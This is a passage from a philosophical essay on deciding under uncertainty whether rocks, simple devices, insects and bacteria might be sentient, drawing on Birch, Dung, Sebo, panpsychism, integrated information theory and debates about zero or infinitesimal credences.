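1. It implies a realistic possibility that the being is sentient, which policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore.
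2. It tells people enough to work out what might harm the being, and to design and assess precautions.

Birch requires positive evidence of sentience. He thinks that being unable to rule sentience out is too low a bar, because our theories are so immature that everything would pass. His requirement is stricter than Matheson's demand for a positive reason, which an expert's word might satisfy. But the evidence needn't show that the being is likely to be sentient.

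Birch calls a being an investigation priority if it is not yet a candidate, but further research could plausibly make it one and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. He proposes that companies wanting to farm such animals, where no welfare rules exist yet, should need a licence and should pay for research where necessary. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) describes the whole approach as asking whether a being is a candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

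Birch's first principle is that we should at least avoid causing gratuitous suffering deliberately, recklessly or negligently. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity causing it is indefensible, such as torturing an animal for fun, or if the activity is defensible but people took too few precautions. Birch doesn't require people to prevent as much suffering as they reasonably can. For example, we could always reasonably stop driving to spare the animals that cars hit, but there is no consensus that we must.

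His second principle extends this duty to uncertain cases. Under it, a decision that might cause a candidate to suffer is reckless or negligent if the person making it hasn't considered which precautions would be proportionate. A cook who is sure that crabs feel nothing still has to learn why scientists think they might, and to consider stunning them before cooking them. The duty depends on the available evidence rather than the person's own credence, so it also applies to the confident sceptic who worried Danaher.

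Precautions are proportionate if they do enough to reduce the risk, given the reasons for the activity and what people know about how severe and lasting the suffering might be. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge this, with experts informing them and elected representatives free to overturn their recommendations. A panel would ideally have at least 150 members and deliberate in groups of 10 to 25. Its members would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. Birch proposes bans on octopus farming and on boiling candidates alive without stunning them, as measures for such panels to debate. A panel could also decide to do nothing. If dust mites turned out to be candidates, for instance, there might be no proportionate way to help them.

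### Why a rock fails and an insect passes

Scientists disagree about what sentience requires, but Birch thinks they can agree on which views deserve attention in practical decisions. He lists five, from the most restrictive to the most inclusive.

| | What sentience requires | Where it could occur |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Brain mechanisms found only in primates | Primates |
| R2 | Mechanisms found only in the neocortex of mammals | Mammals |
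| R3 | The neocortex in mammals, or something that does a similar job in other animals | Mammals, birds and perhaps others |
| R4 | Mechanisms centred on the midbrain | Vertebrates |
| R5 | Those midbrain mechanisms, or something that does a similar job | Vertebrates, insects and perhaps others |

Evidence rules out other views of what sentience depends on. People born without a cerebellum, at the back of the brain, have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. Sentience therefore can't be located by counting neurons, because the cerebellum has 69 billion of them and the cortex has 16 billion. Sentience doesn't require language either, since people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often vividly describe afterwards what they experienced at the time.

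A rock has no forebrain or midbrain and nothing that does a similar job, so it isn't sentient on any of the five views. Birch says the same of a brain-dead patient, even one whose spinal cord still works. The rock also fails to qualify as a candidate because nobody knows what would be bad for it, so nobody could design a precaution. It isn't an investigation priority either, unless someone can describe research that might plausibly make it a candidate.

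Adult insects qualify because they have a brain structure called the central complex, which may do for them what the midbrain does for vertebrates. Behaviour can also help a simple animal to qualify. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report, Birch gives weight to experiments in which hermit crabs weigh the voltage of an electric shock against the quality of their shell. He thinks this suggests that the crab represents the value of the shell it would lose by leaving. The reviewers doubt that such weighing requires consciousness, since a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position. Birch doesn't treat any single result as decisive. Evidence of sophisticated learning, attention, working memory or planning can also make an animal a candidate, even if nobody has shown that it feels pain.

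The simple system, the small device that backs away from damage, probably fails this requirement. Birch allows that an artificial system could qualify if it processed information in ways that some leading theories connect with consciousness. But he discounts signs of sentience that a designer may have built in, and someone built this device to retreat. Whether the animal in the third test case qualifies depends on the evidence behind the one-in-twenty figure, not the figure alone.

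### Doing without a number

Birch does refer to probability, writing for example that the evidence doesn't justify giving "significant probability" to a theory that places sentience in the hindbrain. But he sets no numerical cut-off, and several of his remarks about policy help explain why.

People who hold different views in the table would struggle to agree on a probability of sentience. Someone who favours R1 might put the chance that a crab is sentient at one in a hundred, while someone who favours R5 might put it at nine in ten. They can still agree that both views have enough evidence to be taken seriously, and so that the crab is a candidate. Birch expects this disagreement to outlast today's theories, so policymakers will have to act before it is resolved.

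Deciding what it would be irresponsible to ignore is also partly a value judgement, and Birch dislikes advice that hides experts' values. His example is the closing of British schools in March 2020. He objects that the government's scientific advisers had to weigh the harm to children against the harm to people vulnerable to COVID-19, and that they used their own values instead of the public's. He doesn't claim that they were wrong to recommend closing schools. An official probability threshold for sentience could hide a similar value judgement.

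A precise probability of sentience would be most useful for calculating expected value, but that calculation also needs a common measure of welfare. For public policy, some economists propose measuring welfare in years of life adjusted for well-being. Birch asks whether such a year is worth the same for a dog as for a human, or seven times as much, and thinks we have no good reason to prefer either answer. The expected value would therefore remain uncertain even if we knew the exact probability of sentience.

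He also has a practical worry, similar to the charge of paralysis. So many theories have a very low probability, and they recommend such different things, that a panel that included them all would never make any progress.

These are reasons to keep numerical cut-offs out of public decisions, but they don't show that individuals can't have credences. Birch wants advisers to admit when evidence is weak by using phrases such as "remote chance".

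### Objections to the line

Some serious theories attribute experience very widely. Biopsychists, for example, think that any living tissue can be sentient under the right conditions. Birch replies that biopsychists can accept his list if they recognise that their view is speculative for now. As a comparison, he says that a court deciding whether to switch off a brain-dead patient's life support does not consider the idea that living tissue feels.

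This comparison doesn't show that a small chance of suffering counts for nothing. Taking organs from brain-dead donors saves many lives, which would outweigh a minute chance that the remaining tissue suffers. Ana would therefore agree with the court while still giving biopsychism some weight. Francis's example of walking to the shops has the same problem, because heeding the small chance would again mean giving up a great deal.

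Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why theories centred on the midbrain aren't also speculative. Some scientists claim to have evidence that plants are sentient, yet Birch doesn't classify plants even as investigation priorities, and the reviewers can't find a clear standard that admits the midbrain theories but excludes the claims about plants. Their complaint seems fair for plants but applies less to rocks, because the scientists they cite are writing about living things.

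Another objection is that a lack of evidence for sentience isn't evidence against it. Birch classes spiders and nematode worms as investigation priorities, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some of these animals may be just as sentient as the candidates and merely less studied. They add that even an omnipotent God would fail Birch's test, because we have little idea what could threaten God's welfare. Birch answers that calling something a candidate is meant to start a discussion of precautions, and that where people know too little to design any, they should urgently do the research instead of guessing. That is sensible advice for someone designing tanks for a shrimp farm, but some precautions need almost no knowledge, such as leaving a spider alone.

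A rock is different because we know a good deal about what is inside it. It fails the test because we have evidence that it lacks what all five views require. Someone who thinks experience needs no brain won't be persuaded by this, but she is relying on one of the theories that Birch calls speculative.

Another worry is that a yes-or-no test treats a being that barely qualifies like one that is almost certainly sentient. It does when deciding which beings count, but Birch replies that weak evidence can't justify drastic measures, so an insect and a dog may both be considered and still receive very different protection. The test creates a sharper divide between beings that barely qualify and those that narrowly miss. Crabs and lobsters are candidates, while a related suborder that includes many farmed shrimps is only an investigation priority. Adult insects are candidates, but their larvae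 aren't, because the larvae's central complex isn't fully developed. Birch concedes that different expert panels could easily disagree about insects.

### How radical the consequences could be

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that principles like Birch's and Sebo's, even if they exclude rocks, could greatly reduce the priority of human interests. Suppose we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for good and bad experiences, and many insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive, so their combined interests would far outweigh ours.

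The reviewers ask why it wouldn't then be proportionate to raze London, given how many insects and other animals die there every year. A citizens' panel would never agree to it, but the reviewers suspect this is because its members would be human. If each species had seats in proportion to its numbers, its degree of sentience and its chance of being sentient, insects with a 10% chance of having a millionth of our sentience would get about a hundred seats for every human seat. The reviewers imagine a philosopher, "Birch1", who keeps Birch's principles but concludes that human panels would violate them.

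The reviewers raise a similar objection to Sebo. He takes seriously the possibility that all moral patients have an equal stake in life and that the value of their lives can be added together. If both claims are true, it is apparently better for a runaway trolley to hit one human stranger than two ants. Sebo gives practical reasons for often putting humans first, including our special relationships and our better knowledge of how to help those near us. The reviewers wonder whether these reasons can support advice as mild as his.

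They agree that certain common principles, combined with recent science and engineering, lead to the radical conclusion that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, but neither endorses it. One is tempted to accept it, while the other would sooner reject or qualify any principle that implies it.

Birch can partly answer the argument about insects. It assumes that concern is proportional to a being's capacity for experience and that many slight harms add up to a great one, and neither of his first two principles implies either claim. But his framework then depends heavily on what "proportionate" means, and the reviewers complain that he largely leaves this to committees. They also object that he puts the burden of proof on people who risk harming a candidate. Someone who cared most about liberty could put it on those who want to restrict what people do. Żuradzki (2026), in *The varieties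 of precaution*, likewise asks Birch to justify more fully why he gives priority to not overlooking sentience.

### Dung's middle course

A person can use evidence and discussion to estimate the probabilities and still give each one its due weight. Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, recommends this for AI systems, though the method could apply to any being that might be sentient. He objects to tests that demand credible evidence because, for AI, it is hard to say what would count as credible. He prefers to weight a being's possible interests by the probability that it is sentient, as Ana does. But he admits that choosing the probability can feel like picking a number at random.

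His remedy is to bring together experts with varied backgrounds and theories, have them deliberate, and ask for their credences and reasons. The organisers then check the reasons for mistakes, adjust the credences or give some less weight, and use what they learn in the next round. The resulting credences go into an expected value calculation.

Suppose such a group gives the simple system a one-in-fifty chance of sentience. Most members explain that they were impressed by how the device recoils from a flame. An engineer shows them that one sensor and one switch produce the movement, and they lower the figure to one in two thousand. Their estimate no longer depends on a mistake about how the device works, though they still don't know whether it feels anything.

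Dung and Birch use deliberation for different purposes. In Birch's proposal, a panel of citizens decides which precautions to take, and its decision has authority partly because the panel represents the public. Dung values deliberation only for producing better estimates. He thinks a human vote can't make it legitimate to inflict suffering on other beings, since the victims have no part in the vote. Birch accepts that, realistically, any decision to represent nonhuman interests must come from humans.

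The method changes little for rocks, because Ana would still walk over a single stone. Dung sets aside the charge of fanaticism, which is that a tiny chance of enough suffering could dominate every decision, because he sees it as a general problem for expected value theory. He notes that a reader who prefers an evidence test can still use his procedure by asking the experts what evidence should count as sufficient.

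### Is it a threshold in other words?

Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, call an earlier framework by Birch and others a "threshold approach". That description also partly fits Birch's later framework. Its first condition contains something like an imprecise probability threshold, because enough evidence against an animal's sentience would mean that sentience was no longer a realistic possibility.

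Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a more precise requirement, under which a species might count as a candidate if more than 20% of academics in relevant fields have a credence above 20% that it is sentient. The average credence across all academics in those fields would then have to be above 4% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which is forty times Sebo and Long's figure of one in a thousand. The animal in the third test case could still fail, because if every expert gave it a one-in-twenty chance of being sentient, the average would be 5% but nobody's credence would exceed 20%.

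Without that amendment, the evidence test can produce results that no probability threshold could. Imagine a newly discovered sea creature whose nervous system nobody has examined. With almost no evidence, a biologist gives it a 30% chance of being sentient. She gives a 10% chance to another creature that scientists have studied for decades. Under Birch's test, the well-studied creature can be a candidate while the new one is only an investigation priority. Any threshold low enough to include the creature at 10% would also include the one at 30%.

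Birch also describes the duty to take precautions for candidates as a minimum, and accepts that some people, such as Jains, may think it extends to every living thing. But he regards protecting only the beings one believes are probably sentient as a licence for negligence. Ana can therefore accept his framework for public policy and privately keep giving the rock its trillionth. Ben can accept it too, but he can't cite it to show that the trillionth should count for nothing.

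The two kinds of test would give different answers about rocks if someone produced a clever argument that everything is conscious. A person with a threshold of one in a thousand would have to start considering whether rocks can be harmed if they gave the argument a 1% chance of being right. Birch could still leave rocks out, because the argument wouldn't tell anyone what hurts a rock or how to avoid hurting it.

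## How likely it is that rocks or simple systems can be harmed

The figure of one in a trillion for the rock is stipulated, and someone who tried to estimate a credence might arrive at a quite different one. She might settle on zero, which would remove rocks from every calculation without a threshold. She might also consider an infinitesimal, which in mathematics is a positive number smaller than every positive real number. People who call a risk infinitesimal usually just mean that it is very small, but one in a trillion is a real number, and true infinitesimals add up differently.

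### Whether the credence could be zero

Many philosophers accept regularity, the principle that a rational person gives a claim zero credence only if she is certain it is false. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave similar advice, which he called "Cromwell's rule". Wenmackers reports in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* that Lindley thought we should give a small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change our minds.

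The reason is that after learning some evidence E, a person's credence in a hypothesis H should become P(H and E) ÷ P(E). The top of this fraction can't be larger than P(H), so if P(H) is zero, the new credence is zero too. Pruss (2021) points out that this holds for any evidence that had some chance of turning up. Suppose geologists discovered that lumps of granite produce slow electrical patterns like those in an injured animal's brain, and that anaesthetics stop them. Someone who began with a credence of zero that granite can suffer would have to stay there, even though the same discovery could make someone who began at one in a trillion start to wonder.

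Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, rejects four arguments for regularity, including this one. Another concerns betting. If a man's credence that rocks suffer is zero, he should apparently think it fair to give away a ticket that pays its holder a dollar if they do. But he might lose a dollar and can't gain anything, so the deal doesn't look fair. Easwaran replies that when a bet's expected value is exactly zero, something else can break the tie, so the man can refuse simply because he sees a possible loss and no possible gain. By the same reasoning, a walker whose credence is zero need not ignore rocks completely, and could still prefer a path without stones to one that was otherwise equally good.

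One of the two remaining arguments is that the formula for revising credences divides by P(E), the prior probability of the evidence, so it is undefined when a person learns something to which she gave probability zero. Easwaran answers that other accounts of conditional probability, such as Karl Popper's, don't define it by this fraction. The other argument is that credence zero means certainty that a claim is false. Easwaran thinks a full description of someone's beliefs includes not only her credences but also which possibilities she has ruled out, so two claims can both have credence zero although she has ruled out only one of them.

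His best-known type of case against regularity involves a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a square board. The chance that the dart's exact centre hits the vertical line down the middle is below one in ten, because the line lies inside a strip a tenth as wide as the board. The chance is also below one in a million, because the line lies inside a strip a millionth as wide, and the same reasoning applies to ever narrower strips. The chance is therefore smaller than every positive real number, even though the dart could hit the line.

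The dart example may show that some open possibilities deserve zero probability, but it gives little reason to assign zero to rocks being conscious. The line gets so little probability because infinitely many equally likely lines share a total of 1. The idea that rocks are conscious follows from a few theories of mind, some of which people still defend, so it isn't one of infinitely many equally good rivals. A better argument for zero would be that the idea makes no sense, as Stairs suspected of the claim that bacteria have the moral status of earthworms. But that argument justifies zero only if we are certain it is right, and "this rock is conscious" isn't obviously nonsense like "this bachelor is married."

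### What a true infinitesimal would do

If each stone has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being able to suffer, a million stones carry as much expected harm as one detour. This is an example of what mathematicians call the Archimedean property. *Cardinality Arguments* (Hofweber, 2018) states it for the real numbers as the rule that enough copies of any positive number, however small, will exceed any other number, however large.

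This rule fails for infinitesimal credences. Suppose the walker's credence that a stone will suffer is an infinitesimal, ε, and each injury would count as 1. The expected harm of treading on *n* stones is then *n* × ε. This is always less than the burden of a detour, *c*, because ε is smaller than every positive real number, including *c* ÷ *n*. So no finite number of stones could outweigh the detour, or any other burden that is a positive real number, as long as each stone's pain was finite.

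That would end the paralysis. The walker could admit that every step carries some risk, yet she would have to change her route only to break an exact tie. Only an infinite harm could cause trouble, because an infinite number multiplied by an infinitesimal can be infinite, finite or infinitesimal, depending on the two numbers. Pascal made a similar exception in his wager, where he argued that people should stake everything on the chance of an infinite reward. Wenmackers notes that he excluded cases with infinitely many chances of losing against the chance of winning.

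It is much harder to justify an infinitesimal credence about rocks. Easwaran shows that such a credence is nearly as hard to revise as zero. Evidence that had one chance in a million of turning up can make a hypothesis at most a million times more probable. It could raise a probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, but a million times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal. The discovery about granite would therefore make no practical difference to someone who started with an infinitesimal credence. Only evidence whose own probability was infinitesimal could persuade her. A person who rejects zero to keep an open mind therefore gains very little by choosing an infinitesimal instead.

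Some philosophers doubt that infinitesimal probabilities are coherent even for coins and darts. Timothy Williamson imagines two fair coins, a penny and a dime, each tossed once a second forever, with the dime starting one second after the penny. Let *x* be the chance that the penny always lands heads. The dime should have the same chance of always landing heads, because it goes through the same kind of sequence. The penny's tosses after its first happen at the same moments as the dime's, so the chance that they all land heads should also be *x*. But that chance is 2*x*, because it leaves out the first toss, which has a one-half chance of landing heads. So *x* = 2*x*, and *x* must be zero rather than infinitesimal. Defenders of infinitesimals reply that the two sequences need not have exactly equal chances, and the dispute continues.

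Pruss proves more generally in *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2013) that if the set of possibilities is large enough, nobody can give all of them a positive probability, even using infinitesimals. Wenmackers responds that we can choose a suitable range of numbers for each set of possibilities, though no single range works for every set.

Suppose someone has a 1% credence in a theory of mind, and thinks there is a 1% chance that rocks are conscious if the theory is true. Her credence that rocks are conscious is then at least one in ten thousand. Multiplying ordinary credences never gives an infinitesimal one. She would have to start with an infinitesimal credence to end up with one, and none of the theories that bear on rocks seems to call for that.

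So the credence is probably a positive real number. The example also suggests that it may not be a very small one.

### Panpsychism and the combination problem

The obvious reason to take seriously the possibility that rocks are conscious is panpsychism. According to Chalmers in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, its defenders usually claim only that some fundamental physical entities, such as quarks or photons, have mental states, not that everything has a mind, as the name suggests. Their claim could be true even if rocks had no mental states.

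Few defenders of panpsychism think it a remote possibility. Goff, in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, calls it "highly probable". He argues that physics describes only what matter is disposed to do. An electron's mass, for example, is its disposition to resist acceleration and attract other things, and physics doesn't describe what the electron is like in itself. The brain is the only matter we know from the inside, and it has experiences. Panpsychists think the simplest hypothesis is that other matter has them too.

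Someone who finds this convincing still has to explain how conscious particles could make up a conscious rock. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, asks how the experiences of quarks and photons could combine into the experience of a person. The hardest part is explaining how many subjects, the beings that have experiences, could combine into one. William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together, none of them thinks the whole sentence. Likewise, a billion particles that each have some experience may be only a billion separate subjects.

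Goff proposes that a relation he calls phenomenal bonding can join several subjects into one. *Against Phenomenal Bonding* replies that this doesn't explain how subjects combine. Other panpsychists treat the whole universe as the fundamental conscious thing. Siddharth (2024) notes in *Are composite subjects possible?* that they avoid the problem of how subjects combine, but have to explain how one cosmic subject divides into many.

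Critics usually treat the combination problem as a reason to reject panpsychism, but it also affects whether panpsychists should think rocks are subjects. Human beings plainly are subjects, so a panpsychist needs to explain what unites the particles in a brain into one. If it takes an intricate pattern of activity, rocks aren't subjects, because they lack one. If being close together is enough, rocks are subjects, and so are boots and puddles. Most panpsychists would rather avoid that conclusion, but their reluctance isn't evidence that it's false.

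If only the particles have experiences, the walker can do nothing to help them. The boardwalk and her shoes also contain electrons, so she would disturb about as many on either route, and she doesn't know what would be good or bad for an electron.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, gives some idea of how common these views are among professional philosophers. It had 1,785 respondents, though not all of them answered every question. About 7.5% accepted or leaned towards panpsychism. The survey also asked which groups include some conscious members. About 89% of those who answered chose cats, 65% fish, 35% flies, 24% worms, 7% plants and 2% particles. Rocks and thermostats weren't among the options.

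These percentages are shares of philosophers, so nobody should adopt them as credences. A philosopher who rejects panpsychism might give it a 20% chance or practically none, and the survey doesn't show which. Still, when roughly one philosopher in thirteen leans towards a theory, putting its probability at one in a trillion seems overconfident. A person can think it extremely unlikely that rocks are conscious, but that has to be mainly because they doubt that conscious particles would make a rock conscious.

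### Integrated information and the thermostat

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to a quantity called Φ (the Greek letter phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts would do separately. On this theory, a system is conscious only if its Φ is above zero and higher than that of any other system that overlaps with it.

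The second condition probably excludes rocks. The atoms in a rock push on their neighbours, but the rock hardly acts as a unit, so some small cluster inside it should have a higher Φ than the whole. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), Tononi and Christof Koch say that mere aggregates, such as heaps of sand, aren't conscious. Something within the rock could still have a faint experience, according to the theory.

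Under integrated information theory, simple circuits are stronger candidates for consciousness than rocks. Tononi and Koch accept that a light sensor connected to a memory element could have a minimal experience if each affects the other. A circuit in which signals travel only one way has a Φ of zero, however complicated it is. So on this theory, whether the simple system in the test cases is conscious depends on its wiring. If a damage sensor triggers a switch and the switch starts a motor, with nothing feeding back, the device feels nothing, though adding one wire that carries a signal back might change that.

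Many people find this hard to believe. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a large enough grid of very simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, although it does nothing interesting. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. This could be a reason to give the theory little credence, but one in two thousand would be very low for a theory that neuroscientists take seriously.

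In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers considered the idea that experience accompanies information wherever it occurs, and asked what it would be like to be a thermostat. People have rich experiences, mice presumably have simpler ones, and slugs simpler ones still. He sees no obvious point on this scale at which experience has to stop. A basic thermostat has three states: it can turn on the heating, turn on the cooling or do neither. If it had experiences, it might have three of them, each much simpler than any of ours. Chalmers presented this as a speculation worth taking seriously.

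He also considered rocks, which contain information too because they expand and contract with temperature. He would say that a rock contains conscious systems, but not quite that the rock itself is conscious. Those systems' experiences don't belong to the rock, just as a person's experiences don't belong to the office she is sitting in. This fits with panpsychism and integrated information theory. All three views make experience somewhere inside a rock more likely than most people suppose, but they give little support to the claim that the rock itself feels anything.

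A recent model gives the thermostat a much lower score. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness into five families, according to whether they emphasise behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the self-maintenance of a living body, or a creature's engagement with its surroundings. It lists 37 indicators across the five. On a charitable reading, a thermostat has two of them, because it responds in proportion to what it detects and keeps something steady. The model calculates a probability for each family and averages them, which gives 0.000 for the thermostat and 0.913 for a fly, though the authors made up the fly's results for illustration.

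An output of 0.000 is rounded, so it could represent any probability below one in two thousand, whether one in a trillion or nearly as high as the simple system's. The model also assigns all of its probability to the five families, leaving none for views on which a system's organisation doesn't matter. Someone who gives such views a 1% chance, and thinks a thermostat has a 10% chance of being conscious if one of them is true, should put the thermostat's overall chance at one in a thousand or more. For systems this simple, the chance that the model omits the right theory may matter more than its output.

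### From a conscious rock to an injured one

Even if something in a rock is conscious, a person who steps on the rock harms it only if the rock itself is a subject of experience, it has good or bad feelings, and the step makes those feelings worse.

Suppose, for example, that she is quite sympathetic to panpsychism and gives it a one in ten chance of being true. To keep the example short, we leave out other ways a rock could be conscious. All of the probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the steps above it being true.

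| Step | Probability of this step | Chance that every step so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Panpsychism is true | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The rock as a whole is a subject | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| It has good or bad feelings | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Treading on it affects them | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| The effect is bad | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 million |

By the third line, her credence that the rock is sentient is one in a million. This is a million times the figure in the test case, and exactly the threshold at which the detour became worth taking in the earlier calculation. But that calculation assumed that treading on a sentient rock would certainly injure it. With the last two steps included, the chance of an injury is one in 200 million. If an injury counts as 1 and the inconvenience of the detour counts as a millionth, the expected harm is 200 times smaller than the inconvenience,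 so she can still walk over the rock.

The later steps deserve low probabilities because feelings seem to serve a function in animals that they couldn't serve in a rock. Pain makes an animal pull away and protect the injured part. A rock can't pull away, so it is unclear why it would feel pain, or why a boot would cause it pain when the rock may have spent millions of years under far heavier loads.

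A critic could object that splitting a claim into enough steps will make anything look improbable. This is a real danger if people use their everyday confidence to estimate the later steps in the table. We are confident that boots don't upset rocks because we are confident that rocks have no minds. If a rock did have a mind, we would have been badly wrong about minds in general, and we should be much less sure of the remaining steps. Suppose the walker therefore raises the third and fourth probabilities to one in ten each. The chance of an injury becomes one in two million, and the expected harm is half as bad as the detour, so she still walks straight on, but by a narrow margin.

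The later steps reduce the probability of harm much less for the simple system than for the rock, which widens the gap already present in the test figures. The simple system has a one in two thousand chance of being sentient. If it is, stepping on it may well affect what it feels, because damage is the main thing it responds to. Suppose the chance of this is 50%, and the chance that the effect is bad is 80%. The probability of harming it is then one in five thousand, which makes the expected harm 200 times larger than the burden of the detour.

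### When harm and benefit might cancel

The last line of the table gave the walker's step an even chance of being bad for the rock. If the other half of the probability is that the rock enjoys it, the calculation so far has counted only the bad half. A full expected value includes both:

expected harm = (chance of affecting the rock's feelings) × (chance of hurting × size of pain − chance of pleasing × size of pleasure)

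In the table, the chance of affecting the rock's feelings is one in 100 million. If hurting and pleasing it are equally likely, and the pleasure would be as good as the pain is bad, the two cancel out and the expected harm is zero, however many stones there are. This would conveniently remove rocks from the calculation without a probability threshold or any claim that they aren't conscious.

The weak point is the assumption that a good effect and a bad one are equally likely. The walker assumed this because she had no idea which way the effect would go, but ignorance doesn't justify equal probabilities. She could have listed the possibilities as a sharp pain, a dull ache and a pleasure. If she treated those three as equally likely, the chance of a bad effect would be two in three. The chance changes with her list even though the rock stays the same, so she can't learn anything about rocks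 by dividing probability equally among whatever she happens to list.

A judgment that two outcomes are equally likely can also rest on either evidence or ignorance. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about five hundred heads has evidence that it is fair. Someone who finds a bent coin in the street may also say "fifty-fifty", but only because she doesn't know which side it favours. We need evidence like the first person's to claim that the expected harm is exactly zero.

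Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, adapts an example from Jon Elster in which television broadcasts might attract visitors from space, who might destroy the earth or save it from some other disaster. Rendall thinks it unlikely that these two chances are exactly equal. Without reliable information, he says, it is rational to use whatever we have, even "a flimsy analogy or a vague hunch". He grants that in most cases we have no more reason to think that acting is riskier than not acting. He is discussing the end of the world rather than harm to rocks, but his argument that opposing chances are unlikely to cancel exactly applies to harms of any size.

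The walker can draw a weak analogy with animals. Heavy pressure hurts many of them, and breaking a thing that can feel is usually bad for it. She might also suspect that the worst pains are more bad than the best pleasures are good, in which case even equal chances of harm and benefit wouldn't cancel. A defender of cancellation can reply that the analogy is worthless because pressure hurts animals through nerves, which rocks don't have. That seems largely right, but exact cancellation requires the analogy to provide no evidence at all, which is a strong claim.

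For a single stone, though, the chances of hurting and pleasing it don't have to cancel exactly. Suppose the analogy shifts the odds to 51% for hurting and 49% for pleasing, with effects of equal size. The expected harm is then 2% of one in 100 million, which is 5,000 times smaller than the inconvenience of the detour. If the effect were certain to be bad, the expected harm would still be 100 times smaller. If it were certain to be good, the stone would get a tiny expected benefit. She doesn't even need to estimate the odds, because she should skip the detour whatever they are. The exact odds would matter only if a very large number of stones were affected.

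They matter much sooner for the simple system. If there is a 50% chance of affecting any feelings it has, and an effect is 80% likely to hurt it and 20% likely to please it, subtracting the expected pleasure lowers the expected harm from 200 to 150 times the cost of the detour. The harm would fall to the cost of the detour only if the chance that an effect hurts were 50.2% or less.

If the device feels anything, the state that drives it away from a flame is more likely to be unpleasant than pleasant, even though somebody built it to retreat. Birch discounts designed behaviour of this kind as evidence of sentience, and a sceptic might infer that the retreat tells us nothing, so that we know no more about what the device would like than about what a rock would. That doesn't follow, because the retreat may be very poor evidence that the device feels anything and still be evidence of whether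 the feeling, if there is one, is pleasant or unpleasant.

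## Tiny chances multiplied by enormous numbers

Ana walks over a stone because the detour is a million times as bad as the expected harm. That comparison sets one stone against one detour, and it can come out differently when a single choice affects a great many stones. Suppose a button would crush 10¹⁵ pebbles, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being sentient, and crushing a sentient pebble causes one painful injury. The expected harm of pressing it is

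10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 1,000 injuries

Ana should therefore not press the button, even if pressing it would certainly save 900 people from an equally painful injury. Those people would suffer for the sake of pebbles that almost certainly feel nothing. Critics were looking for this kind of verdict, and habitually ignoring single stones does not prevent it.

The figure of 1,000 injuries doesn't show how the risk is spread. Pebbles are so alike that if one can suffer, nearly all of them probably can. Pressing the button therefore has about one chance in a trillion of causing 10¹⁵ injuries, and otherwise it hurts nobody. If each pebble's sentience were instead independent of the others', pressing the button would almost certainly hurt about a thousand of them. The expected value is the same in both cases, but people who would make a sacrifice to spare a thousand almost certain victims may well refuse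 to make it to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of 10¹⁵ injuries.

Large numbers aren't a problem by themselves, because benefits often grow with the number of stones. A quarry that crushes a million tonnes of rock a year crushes the equivalent of 10¹¹ ten-gram pebbles, and the expected harm is a tenth of an injury. A benefit of a trillionth of a unit per pebble would justify that. At the walker's rate, where ten seconds are worth a millionth of a unit, a trillionth of a unit is ten millionths of a second of somebody's convenience. The button is different because its benefit per pebble is even smaller.

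The numbers are even larger for bacteria. Suppose the Earth has 10³⁰ of them, a round figure for illustration, and each has the same chance of being sentient as the rock. If a bacterium's pain mattered as much as a painful injury to a person, an event that hurt them all would have an expected harm of 10¹⁸ injuries. If it mattered a billionth as much, the expected harm would still be a billion injuries. Nobody can hurt every bacterium, but suppose a course of antibiotics kills ten trillion. If each one's pain mattered as much as a person's injury, the expected harm would be ten injuries, a strong reason to put up with a sore throat instead. If it mattered a billionth as much, the expected harm would be a hundredth of that from one detour. The decision therefore depends on how much a bacterium could feel, and we know even less about that than about whether it feels anything.

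### Small beings in vast populations

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) works through such totals assuming classical utilitarianism, the view that we ought to produce the most pleasure and least pain overall. He starts with a puzzle from Derek Parfit. A million people have a million units of pleasure each. A population of two million with 999,999 units each seems better, since it has nearly twice as much pleasure and everyone is almost as happy. Four million with 999,998 units each seems better again. If we keep doubling the population and taking a unit from each person, we end with an enormous population in which everyone has a single unit of pleasure. Parfit called the idea that we should choose this last population the repugnant conclusion.

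Sebo replaces the enormous human population with ants. Utilitarianism implies that, other things being equal, we should create the ants rather than a smaller number of humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total. Sebo calls this the rebugnant conclusion. In a second version, "Pascal's bugging", we should put a large population of small animals first even though they have only a low chance of being sentient.

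The ant case involves real pleasure in very small amounts, but Pascal's bugging, like the pebble button, may involve none at all, and almost certainly involves none if the chance of sentience is small enough. A person could accept that many small pleasures add up to a great one and still refuse to give up much for a population that probably feels nothing.

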